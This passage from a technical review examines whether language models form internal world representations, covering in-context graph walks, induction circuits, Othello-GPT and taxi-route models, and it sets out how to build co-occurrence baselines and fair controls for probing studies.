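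The new structure can exist alongside the old one. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled order around a ring, the usual weekly circle stayed in the first two components and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Llama still learned to predict neighbors on the scrambled ring.

### Copying what came next

There is a much simpler way to make valid predictions, which is to copy a word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbors, so the copied word is always a valid step. Counting the transitions gives a baseline:

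$$\hat P(b \mid a) = \frac{\#(a \to b)}{\sum_{c}\#(a \to c)}$$

If "bird" has followed "apple" three times and "house" has followed it once, the baseline gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%. Its accuracy is then 1, even if "apple" has two more neighbors that have not yet followed it in the walk. Predicting those neighbors as well would not raise the accuracy.

Park and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation. They calculated how often the current word would already have appeared if the words were independent draws. For 16 words, the chance is 1 − (15/16)⁵⁰, or 96%, after 50 draws, whereas Llama took about 1,000 words to reach an accuracy of 0.90. On larger graphs, too, the copying curves did not match the shape of Llama's, which rose slowly and then faster. They took the mismatch as a sign of "a more intriguing mechanism".

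The mismatch shows that Llama does not copy perfectly as soon as copying is possible. But scoring below the copying baseline is no evidence that a model does more than copy, and Llama generally scored below it on hexagonal graphs. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, used similar curves for the same task and noted that the curves show when copying becomes possible, not the most a model could learn about the graph. A model that had inferred the grid could score above the baseline by predicting steps the walk had not yet taken.

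### Induction circuits

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed that Llama solves the task by copying, using a mechanism that researchers had already found in many language models. The mechanism involves attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens into the current token's activation. An induction circuit combines two kinds:

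1. A previous-token head adds information about each word's predecessor to its activation. In the sequence "apple bird", the activation for "bird" now also contains information about "apple".
2. When "apple" appears again, an induction head gives high weight to earlier positions whose predecessor was "apple". One of these is "bird", so the head raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. He then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero while the model processed 1,400-word grid walks.

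| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Words on this grid have three neighbors on average, so spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.19. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads eliminates most of the improvement over that baseline, and accuracy then stops rising with more context. Removing the top induction heads instead makes accuracy rise more slowly.

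Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid in the activations in place but reduced accuracy to 0.40, so the grid is not enough for good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads broke up the grid.

### A grid from random vectors

Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads, which mix each word's activation with that of the word before it. In a walk, the previous word is always a neighbor, so a word's average activation over many appearances contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbors.

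A 3-by-3 grid is small enough to work out by hand. Give the nine nodes vectors $e_1$ to $e_9$ of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and number the nodes row by row. These vectors contain no information about the grid, since every pair is equally far apart. Now add to each node's vector the average of its neighbors' vectors. The top left corner and the node to its right become

$$\tilde e_1 = e_1 + \tfrac12(e_2 + e_4), \qquad \tilde e_2 = e_2 + \tfrac13(e_1 + e_3 + e_5)$$

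Their dot product was 0 and is now 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83. Two corners on the same side share one neighbor, which gives them a dot product of 0.25. Opposite corners share none and stay at 0. Finding the two main components of all nine vectors gives these coordinates, up to scale and rotation:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.26) | (1, 1) |
| Center | (−1.26, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.26, 0) |
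| Bottom | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.26) | (1, −1) |

The sides bulge a little, but every node is in the right place. The two components account for 60% of the variance, compared with 25% for any two directions before the mixing. Neighbors have similar values in patterns that change slowly across the grid, so mixing strengthens these patterns. It weakens patterns that alternate from one node to the next. Slowly changing patterns also dominate the eigenvectors of word co-occurrence tables.

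Arditi's demonstration used the same mixing rule on the 4-by-4 grid, with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Random vectors of this length are almost at right angles to each other, so the small example is a close idealization of his demonstration. He saw no structure in the plot before mixing and a clear grid after a single step.

Real activations show signs of the same mixing. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average activations for "math" and the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

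Real attention heads, however, transform the previous word's activation before adding it, and each head can pass on only part of it. Arditi also points out that the previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, so his account does not explain why the grid takes so many words to appear.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible answer in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They analyze a simplified network whose attention follows a generalized version of the induction pattern. In their theory, the activation for a word at position *k* approaches a fixed vector, with an error of at most a constant divided by √*k*. The bound at position 1,400 is about a fifth of the bound at position 50. Each layer then mixes these vectors according to the graph, so the slow patterns become increasingly dominant. The theory assumes the attention pattern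 instead of deriving it, but they report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

### Does the model use the grid?

Two experiments found that changing the grid affects the model's predictions. Arditi calls the grid a byproduct of how the model solves the task, but if it were only that, changing it should not affect the predictions.

Park and colleagues changed the activation of the last word so that its first two principal components matched those of another word on the grid. The model's probability for the other word's neighbors rose from 0.16 to 0.55, and to 0.65 when they changed three components. A random change left it almost unchanged, at 0.17.

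Ransome (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, 2026) replicated the grid and removed it from the activations by deleting the three directions that best captured it over ten walks. He compared this with removing what he calls copy heads, which appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads.

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
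| The three grid directions | 69.5% |
| Top 32 copy heads | 28% |
| Top 32 copy heads and the grid directions | 20% |

Ransome concludes that the grid accounts for a significant part, but not all, of the copy heads' contribution to accuracy. This corrects the claim that the grid is a byproduct, but does not show that the model uses it as a map. An induction circuit must identify the current word and its predecessors. If the grid directions carry some of that information, deleting them will make copying less accurate. Similarly, giving "apple" the components of "sand" may make the induction heads retrieve the words that followed "sand".

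### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies transitions and infers the overall structure. They built prompts from 100-token segments of two walks, one on the 4-by-4 grid and one on a ring of 16 words, and varied the share from each walk.

They first argue that the model needed more context to follow the grid than the ring. They describe this as a bias against complex structures because the grid's 24 connections take 96 bits to list, the ring's 16 take 64, and they expect induction heads to treat both graphs alike. But a walk of the same length also repeats each step more often on the ring. Counting both directions, the grid has 48 possible steps and the ring has 32, so in a walk of 1,400 steps each one occurs about 29 times on the grid and 44 times on the ring. If copying becomes more reliable with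 repetition, the ring should be easier even without a bias toward simple graphs.

In a version where both graphs used the same 16 words, an even mixture of the walks produced both shapes in the activations, in directions at right angles to each other. Kowalyshyn and colleagues say that copying would have produced a single blend. However, neighbor mixing could produce the same result. If the two arrangements of the words are unrelated, the slow patterns of one graph will be nearly at right angles to those of the other, and a blend of the two sets of neighbors can strengthen both. By their energy measure, the match to the graph also got worse with more context. The energy, which is lower for a better match, rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens.

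The interventions are their most direct evidence. The researchers paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word, then copied the last word's activation from one run into the other. They scored how far this moved the model's preference toward the word's neighbors in the graph the activation came from, with 0 for no change and 1 for a full transfer. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30 of 32.

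To rule out copying, they looked at steps that never appeared in the receiving prompt. The transplanted activation favored these too in the late layers. But the activation came from a 1,400-token walk on the other graph, and that walk almost certainly contained those steps many times. By layer 30, the activation could already include predictions copied from the walk. A better control would remove the same steps from both prompts.

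Steering uses an average over many prompts, which avoids transplanting the result of one particular prompt. The researchers subtracted the average activation over 1,000 ring prompts from the average over 1,000 grid prompts and added five times the difference to the activations on new ring prompts. This moved the preference 45% of the way to the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and −1% for a vector built from shuffled labels. Steering was much less effective for steps that were not in the prompt.

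The 45% shift is evidence of a general signal for the type of graph, but that signal could be as simple as word frequency. A walk on the grid visits the four central words twice as often as the corners, while a walk on the ring visits every word equally often. Central words also have more neighbors, so raising their probability would tend to favor the grid. Comparing the ring with a grid whose opposite edges connect would remove this difference, because every word in the grid would then have four neighbors.

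### Questions that copying cannot answer

Transition counts can explain why a model predicts next steps accurately after a fairly short walk, and mixing each word with its predecessors can explain a grid in the activations. Neither would let the model predict a step the walk has never taken or identify which word lies two places below another, but a model with a usable map could do both.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested the second ability. Their prompts contained a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairs of words in which the second was two places below the first. The model then had to give the partner of a new word. The four open models reached at most about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid, although their activations reflected the grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some exceeded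 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

Even the 40% accuracy may require little knowledge of the grid. Only eight pairs fit the two-step rule, and the prompt gave six of them, which used 12 of the 16 words. The question used a 13th, so guessing among the three unused words would be right 33% of the time.

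Lepori and colleagues also found that the models struggled to name a valid next step when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came in the model's reply, even though the grid in the activations was just as good as when the model continued the walk directly. The poor performance fits the copying account, since the last token before the answer is no longer a word from the walk and does not directly trigger the induction circuit. The researchers call the representations largely "inert".

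The best evidence that models do more than copy comes from Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They gave models up to 32 worked demonstrations before a question about moving two places to the right. Each demonstration had its own walk, with the words in different positions, so a model could not copy the answer from an earlier one. Accuracy rose for all nine models, and demonstrations from differently shaped graphs also helped.

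The demonstrations made the models depend more on the graph, but did not make it easier to read from the activations. Erasing the directions from which a probe could recover the graph lowered the probability of the right answer more than erasing random directions did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations than without.

This result exceeds a baseline that counts single transitions, because the answer is never next to the word in the question, but it does not exceed every baseline built from the prompt's statistics. Words two places apart on the grid often appear two places apart in the walk, so counting those pairs would narrow down the candidates, and the example pairs would eliminate some of the rest. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that elimination contributed to the gains. Their random directions also control only for the amount of information erased, not for other information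 relevant to the task. A stronger baseline would combine two-step counts with elimination and be tested on the same questions as the models.

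## Board games and grid worlds

Averaged word vectors are a poor baseline for a property that changes with every token. In a game transcript, the token for a square has the same static vector in every game, but the piece on that square depends on the whole sequence of moves. The closest equivalent of word co-occurrence is a summary that records how often each move has occurred, which moves came last, and who made them, but leaves out the rules. Researchers also probe an untrained network of the same design, whose activations contain the moves in scrambled form but reflect no learning. How hard these baselines are to beat depends on how the moves produce the state.

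### When counting is enough

The simplest case comes from *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026). The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random walks over a square grid. Each walk starts at the origin and must reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. The network receives up to eight steps, but no coordinates, and predicts the next step.

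Position on this grid is just the sum of the steps:

$$x_t = \#\text{right} - \#\text{left}, \qquad y_t = \#\text{up} - \#\text{down}$$

The five steps right, right, up, left, up lead to *x* = 2 − 1 = 1 and *y* = 2, as do the other 29 orders of the same steps. A linear probe on the trained network recovers each coordinate divided by time, here 1/5 = 0.2 and 2/5 = 0.4, and the logarithm of time, here ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

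The network computes the first two by averaging. Its first attention layer gives nearly equal weight to every step so far, and opposite steps have opposite vectors. If *a* is the vector for right and *b* the vector for up, the average over the five steps is

$$\tfrac15\,(a + a + b - a + b) = 0.2\,a + 0.4\,b$$

In a grid world, counting the moves in each direction gives the exact position, so no probe score for position could show that the network does more than count. A baseline could average the vectors for the moves, as it does with the word vectors in a name. Even random vectors would work, because a probe could recover the share of each move from their average.

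The researchers found that the networks process their input in two stages. After the first attention layer, the three quantities account for 86 to 99% of the variance in the activations. At this stage, most networks trained with different endpoints or obstacles arrange positions almost identically (0.95 to 0.97 on an index where 1 is a perfect match). The next layer uses this shared arrangement to make predictions for the particular task, and the networks become less similar.

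In the version with obstacles, three positions allow the same next steps, but the early activations still differ between them. The network therefore keeps more information than it needs for the next prediction, probably because averaging provides position with almost no extra computation.

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, an older design that reads one step at a time and updates a running summary. These predicted about as well as the transformers on most versions of the task, and probes could recover position from them too. But the same three quantities accounted for only 48 to 79% of the variance in their activations. A clean map in the activations therefore depends partly on the network's design and is not necessary for good predictions.

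### When order matters

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's own color, so a disc can change color many times during a game.

In Othello, the same moves played in a different order can leave different boards. Suppose one game from the standard opening position goes d3, c3, f5, e3 and another goes d3, e3, f5, c3. Black plays d3 and f5 in both, and White plays c3 and e3, but the disc on d4 ends up white in the first game and black in the second. Black's d3 turns that disc black in both games. White's c3 turns it back only in the first, when there is still a white disc on e5 to trap it against. A baseline that receives only the squares each player has used must give the same answer for both games, so it gets one of them wrong.

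### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from game transcripts. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

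They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear result means little, because the untrained network's random weights already preserve enough information about the moves to classify about three squares in four, and training improves the linear probe by only a few points. With the nonlinear probe, however, training on random games removes over 90% of the errors.

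To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. The network's predictions then shifted toward the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The transcript of moves had not changed, so a summary of the moves could not explain this shift.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works well after all if it labels each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. Black discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's, so a linear probe for black discs would have to reverse its weights after every move. Editing activations along the new probe's directions also changed the network's predicted moves.

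Later work extended the result to other models and games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. In a 2024 study of chess, Adam Karvonen argued from both outputs and probes that a model trained on chess transcripts tracks the true state of the game, according to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). Chess needs its own baseline, such as guessing that each square holds the last piece that moved there.

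### How far a summary of the moves gets

An untrained network is a fairly weak baseline, because a simple probe may not extract everything its activations preserve. *How High Is 0.6?* provides a stronger baseline for Othello by training classifiers directly on summaries of the moves, none of which simulates flips. Each summary in the table adds to the one above it. The scores are accuracies on games of random legal moves.

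| Input | Black / white / empty | Mine / theirs / empty |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Plus who placed a disc there, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Othello-GPT, linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Othello-GPT, nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The full summary beats the linear probe for black and white, and giving a linear classifier the activations as well as the summary does not improve its accuracy. For "mine" and "theirs", adding the activations raises accuracy by 18 percentage points.

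Most of the baseline's 0.80 comes from empty squares, which it always gets right because nobody has played there. On occupied squares it is right only 64% of the time. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" is right on at least 97% of occupied squares, even if all of its errors fall there. This is the clearest case in the published comparisons of a network computing something that its co-occurrence baseline leaves out. A summary that approximated flips with simple rules would score higher than 0.80, but it would also include some of the rules of Othello.

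### Many local rules

In 2024, jylin04 and colleagues described Othello-GPT's internal computations as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual neurons that follow such heuristics, but also describes the network as updating a board and then using it to find legal moves.

The two descriptions are compatible. Othello's rule for flipping discs is local, since it applies separately to each of the eight directions from the new disc. A network with enough local rules could work out the right board in almost every game. The important test is whether those rules still work together in unusual positions, which average accuracy barely measures.

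### Legal moves without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a program can make legal moves with little information about the board. In their version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

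They therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression test takes two move sequences that lead to the same state and samples 30 continuations that the model accepts as plausible after one of them. The model fails if it rejects any of the 30 after the other sequence. Their distinction test takes two different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are legal from only one of them.

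Most of their models learned from taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consists of an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The table compares these models with the two versions of Othello-GPT, whose entries in the first two columns come from Li and colleagues.

| Model | Legal next move | State probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
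| Taxi, untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A probe can thus find the right state over 90% of the time in a model that fails both new tests. But the compression test is strict. If the 30 continuations were independent, a score of 0.50 would require agreement on about 98% of them. In championship games, the order of the opening moves may also indicate how strong the players are, so different predictions from the same position may be justified.

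The detour test doesn't have this problem. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen move with the legal move it had given the lowest probability. The taxi model trained on shortest paths completed 99% of its routes without an illegal turn when no moves were replaced, 66% when 1% were replaced, and 6% when 10% were replaced. At the same replacement rates, the Othello model trained on championship games fell from 100% to 70% and then to 1%, while the one trained on random games stayed at 96% or above even with half its moves replaced.

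They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk taxi model's routes and concluded that the model was very far from recovering Manhattan's true map, because the drawn map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

### A good map, badly used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a much better map inside the random-walk taxi model than its routes suggest. They averaged the activations of rides passing through each intersection to get a vector for that intersection. A linear probe on these vectors predicted the coordinates of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude in an untrained network. The untrained scores are surprisingly high, probably because rides through neighboring intersections share many origins and destinations, which makes the intersections'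 vectors similar even with random weights.

The coordinates alone don't show that the model uses a map. To test whether it does, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the vector for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then chose the turn that leads to the destination from that intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of tests with random intersections.

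They trace the bad routes to interference. The model packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so their vectors overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the vectors for other intersections can make illegal turns more likely. In 94 of the 146 pairs of routes they examined, the model failed the compression test even though both routes decoded to the correct intersection. Strengthening the correct signal throughout each ride raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so weak signals explain part of the failure but perhaps not all.

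This defense applies only to the model trained on random walks, in which the researchers could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections. In the two models trained on shortest paths, they could reliably identify only 13% and 17%, so Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still holds for those models.

### States that share their next moves

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what trained networks carry over to new tasks. They gave Othello boards random yes-or-no labels, trained each network further on a small sample, and checked how it labeled other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for games that reach the same board, and often different answers for games that reach different boards.

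Earlier training on Othello made all five types of network worse at telling boards apart. The transformer scored 0.84 on this without the earlier training and 0.62 with it. The networks were especially likely to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

Co-occurrence statistics would lead us to expect a model trained on prediction to place boards with the same legal moves close together, because those boards have the same immediate continuations, much as "Oslo" and "Bergen" have many of the same neighbors. But this grouping does not rule out a detailed map. In the random-walk taxi model, 91% of intersection vectors are closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, yet almost every intersection can still be identified from its vector.

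A model can also predict well without learning the expected laws. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. When they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, the formulas that best described its predictions differed between samples of solar systems, and none matched Newton's law.

### From transcripts to ordinary text

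The Othello experiments show that a network trained only to predict the next token can form and use an internal state that a summary of the tokens does not contain. This result is evidence against the claim that prediction can never lead beyond surface statistics.

The Othello evidence is much weaker when applied to any particular language model. An Othello transcript lists every move, and the moves determine the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of what happens. The coherent Othello network also learned from random play, which covers strange positions as readily as sensible ones. Championship games are more like ordinary text because people chose the moves for a purpose, and the network trained on them was not coherent. However, it had less than 1% as many games to learn from, so the failure may be due to the amount of data as well as the kind.

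Nor do these results say much about the latitude of Oslo or the year a person died. Those facts stay the same throughout a text, so a model can associate them with a name without updating anything. The closer parallel is a story in which someone moves a key from a box to a drawer and back, where the same sentences in a different order leave the key in a different place. (The random walks over words in a prompt are a partial parallel, but there the graph itself never changes.)

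Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study includes one test of this kind on ordinary language models, which were given statements about how three people were seated, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 answered every puzzle correctly when the statements settled the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it gave the same judgments on all five further statements in only 21% of cases. If the five judgments were independent, it would have agreed on about 73% of individual statements. The eight models tested are now old, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but we can't tell from their accuracy on puzzles with only one possible arrangement.

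## How to build a co-occurrence control

The first step in building a control is to write down what the model is claimed to have, because the right baseline depends on it. If the claim is only that activations contain some information about latitude, guessing the mean latitude is a good enough baseline. If the claim is that the model has a map, the baseline should predict locations as well as word associations allow. The score should also measure something that a map provides and country labels don't, such as the order of towns within a country.

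### Seven baselines

The table lists seven baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column gives the explanation we can rule out if the model clearly outperforms the baseline in that row.

| Baseline | What it uses | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean | Nothing about the item | The vectors contain no usable information |
| Group oracle | The item's true group | Correct group labels are enough for this score |
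| PMI rows | Counts of words near the name | Direct word counts are enough |
| Averaged word vectors | One fixed vector per word | Fixed word associations are enough |
| Entity vectors | One fixed vector for the right place or person | Fixed associations are enough once the referent is known |
| Input embeddings | The model's own token vectors, averaged | The model's vocabulary is enough, without its layers |
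| Scrambled context | The whole model, with the words in random order | The model needs the words but not their order |

The scores don't always follow this order. For example, the country oracle beat every version of Llama-2 on places, and Llama-2's averaged input embeddings did worse than entity vectors. The oracle is mainly a check on the score, so if it does very well, the researcher should also report how well each representation orders items within groups.

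PMI rows usually predict less than compressed vectors but are easier to inspect. A researcher can see which words contribute to a prediction and delete particular counts, as Karkada and colleagues did with the months. Input embeddings have the advantage of coming from the model's own training text, but they are not pure co-occurrence statistics, because training adjusts them together with the layers that use them. They can also score poorly just because the model splits names into meaningless fragments.

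Scrambling is most useful when the input is a sentence. For the headlines whose dates Gurnee and Tegmark predicted, a researcher could shuffle the words of each headline and train a new probe. If the score stayed the same, the headlines' vocabulary would be enough to explain it.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses scrambled prompts as a baseline to study whether different language models arrange concepts in the same way. Hu and colleagues put about 300 words into six templates, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving *w*", and compared the models' tables of similarities between the words. To scramble the prompts, they pooled the words from all six templates and assigned them to positions at random. The models' arrangements were much more alike with real prompts than with scrambled ones, and the gap widened in later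 layers. The arrangements were also more like each other than like those of word2vec or GloVe. Hu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence statistics cannot explain the similarity between models.

The scrambling result shows that word order matters, but scrambling destroys common phrases as well as grammar, so phrase statistics could still explain the result. Scrambled text is also unlike most of what the models learned from. The comparison with static vectors omits the most relevant pair, word2vec and GloVe. If those two resemble each other as much as two language models do, word associations alone can produce that much similarity.

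### Matching the comparison

The researcher should score the model and the baseline only on items that both cover, so that the comparison differs only in the vectors. Places and people without an entity vector are harder for every representation, so entity vectors scored only on the items they cover would look too good next to a model scored on every item.

The model's activations and the co-occurrence control should also be tested with the same kind of probe. The name "Oslo" already determines the city's latitude, so a large enough lookup table could predict it from the name alone. More generally, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model's activations cannot contain more information about a property than the input sentence does. Representations differ in how easily a probe can extract that information, so the comparison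 is unfair if one side has a more powerful probe. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, so a linear comparison is worth repeating with nonlinear probes on both sides.

Activations usually contain many more numbers than static vectors, which gives the probe more inputs to fit. Principal component analysis can reduce the activations to the same length as the static vectors, typically 300. The researcher should fit it on the training items only. They should also report the score without compression, because compression keeps the directions in which activations vary most and may discard those that encode the property.

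A language model also has many layers, while a static embedding has only one set of vectors, so choosing the layer with the best test score favors the model. If 32 layers were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would average about two standard errors above the true value. The bias is smaller in practice because real layers are similar to one another, and it is easy to avoid. Barenholtz set aside a fifth of the training items, chose the layer that did best on them, retrained the probe on all the training items and used the test set once. When he held out continents, he fixed the layer in advance, because the original training set included places from every continent.

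Ideally, the static vectors would come from training word2vec on the language model's own training text, which would remove differences in corpus size and content from the comparison. This is possible for some open models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared together in the training text of the OLMo models and GPT-J. The average count for a type of fact strongly predicted whether the model developed a linear representation of it. Pythia would be convenient for places and dates, since Barenholtz has already tested it and its training text is known.

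Finally, the uncertainty has to reflect how the items cluster. If a probe puts one Peruvian town in Spain, it will probably misplace others too, so 50 Peruvian towns provide much less evidence than 50 independent items. With an average of *m* places per country and a correlation of ρ between the errors of two places in the same country, the variance of an average error grows by a factor of about

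$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The 6,690 test places in Barenholtz's comparison come from 273 countries and territories, or about 24.5 each. With a ρ of 0.3, the factor is about 8, so the test set is equivalent to about 830 independent places, and a standard error that ignores the clustering is almost three times too small. The problem would be worse if some countries had many more test places than others. Barenholtz accounts for the clustering by resampling whole countries with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the score each time. For historical figures, he resamples whole centuries. He keeps the trained probes fixed, so his intervals leave out the variation that would come from training on different places.

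### Why random labels are not enough

Probing studies often use a different control, which keeps the vectors and changes the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it for parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. They trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of the language model ELMo. A word's meaning and grammar don't help predict a random tag, so the probe has to memorize it.

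Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags. A linear probe was right on 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was right on 97.3% of real tags and 92.8% of random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network's high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the neural network can memorize almost any set of tags.

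The control helps in choosing a probe, but static vectors also pass it, as PMI vectors did in the color study by Abdou and colleagues. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) gives an even clearer example, with a probe that assigned each text to one of ten emotions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5% |
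| Classifier on weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on the best layer | 63.6% |

The best layer scores 53 points above the shuffled labels but only 9 points above the word counts. Reporting only the first comparison would make the model look much better than it is.

Random labels are even less informative for place names. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can predict random labels better than chance only for words it saw in training. In a typical study of places, every test name is new, so the control score is no better than chance for any representation, and selectivity gives the same information as the ordinary test score.

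The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". By that standard, GloVe also encodes latitude, so high selectivity doesn't rule out co-occurrence as the explanation. Replacing the activations with random vectors has the same limitation. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) uses random vectors with the same variance as BERT's, but ordinary word vectors would also beat these on any property that word associations reflect.

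A better label control shuffles labels only among similar items. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for word categories, exchanging labels between tokens of similar frequency, length and type. This tests whether those features explain the result, but not whether word associations do. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so stronger evidence requires more shuffles.

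A co-occurrence control instead keeps the labels and changes the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues used such a control for grammar in eleven languages, comparing BERT with fixed word vectors. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. It provided more information about the grammatical relations between words in every language they analyzed, but at most 12% more.

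### Measuring what the model adds

Subtracting the baseline's score from the model's can give the wrong answer if the baseline and the model contain different information. Suppose static vectors identify every place's country perfectly, while a model's activations contain only each place's position within its country. About 96% of the variance in coordinates lies between countries, so the static vectors score 0.96 and the activations at most 0.04. The difference is at most −0.92, even though the activations contain exactly the information that the static vectors lack.

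Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both sets of vectors. With *S* for the static vectors and *A* for the activations, the model's contribution is

$$\mathrm{score}([S;A]) - \mathrm{score}([S;0])$$

where [*S*;*A*] means the two vectors joined end to end, and the zeros keep the input the same length. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, which is the correct contribution. The method also changed a result about RoBERTa. Subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the input embeddings fades.

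Before fitting a ridge probe, the researcher should put both sets of vectors on the same scale. Otherwise the penalty favors the set with larger numbers, because larger numbers need smaller weights. Barenholtz matched the scales when he joined static vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations. Adding the static vectors left R² at 0.88 for both coordinates and did not change the within-country correlations. The static vectors therefore gave this probe nothing useful that the activations lacked, and simple subtraction was not misleading here.

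It also helps to express the gain as a share of the possible improvement, as *How High Is 0.6?* does:

$$U = \frac{\text{model} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

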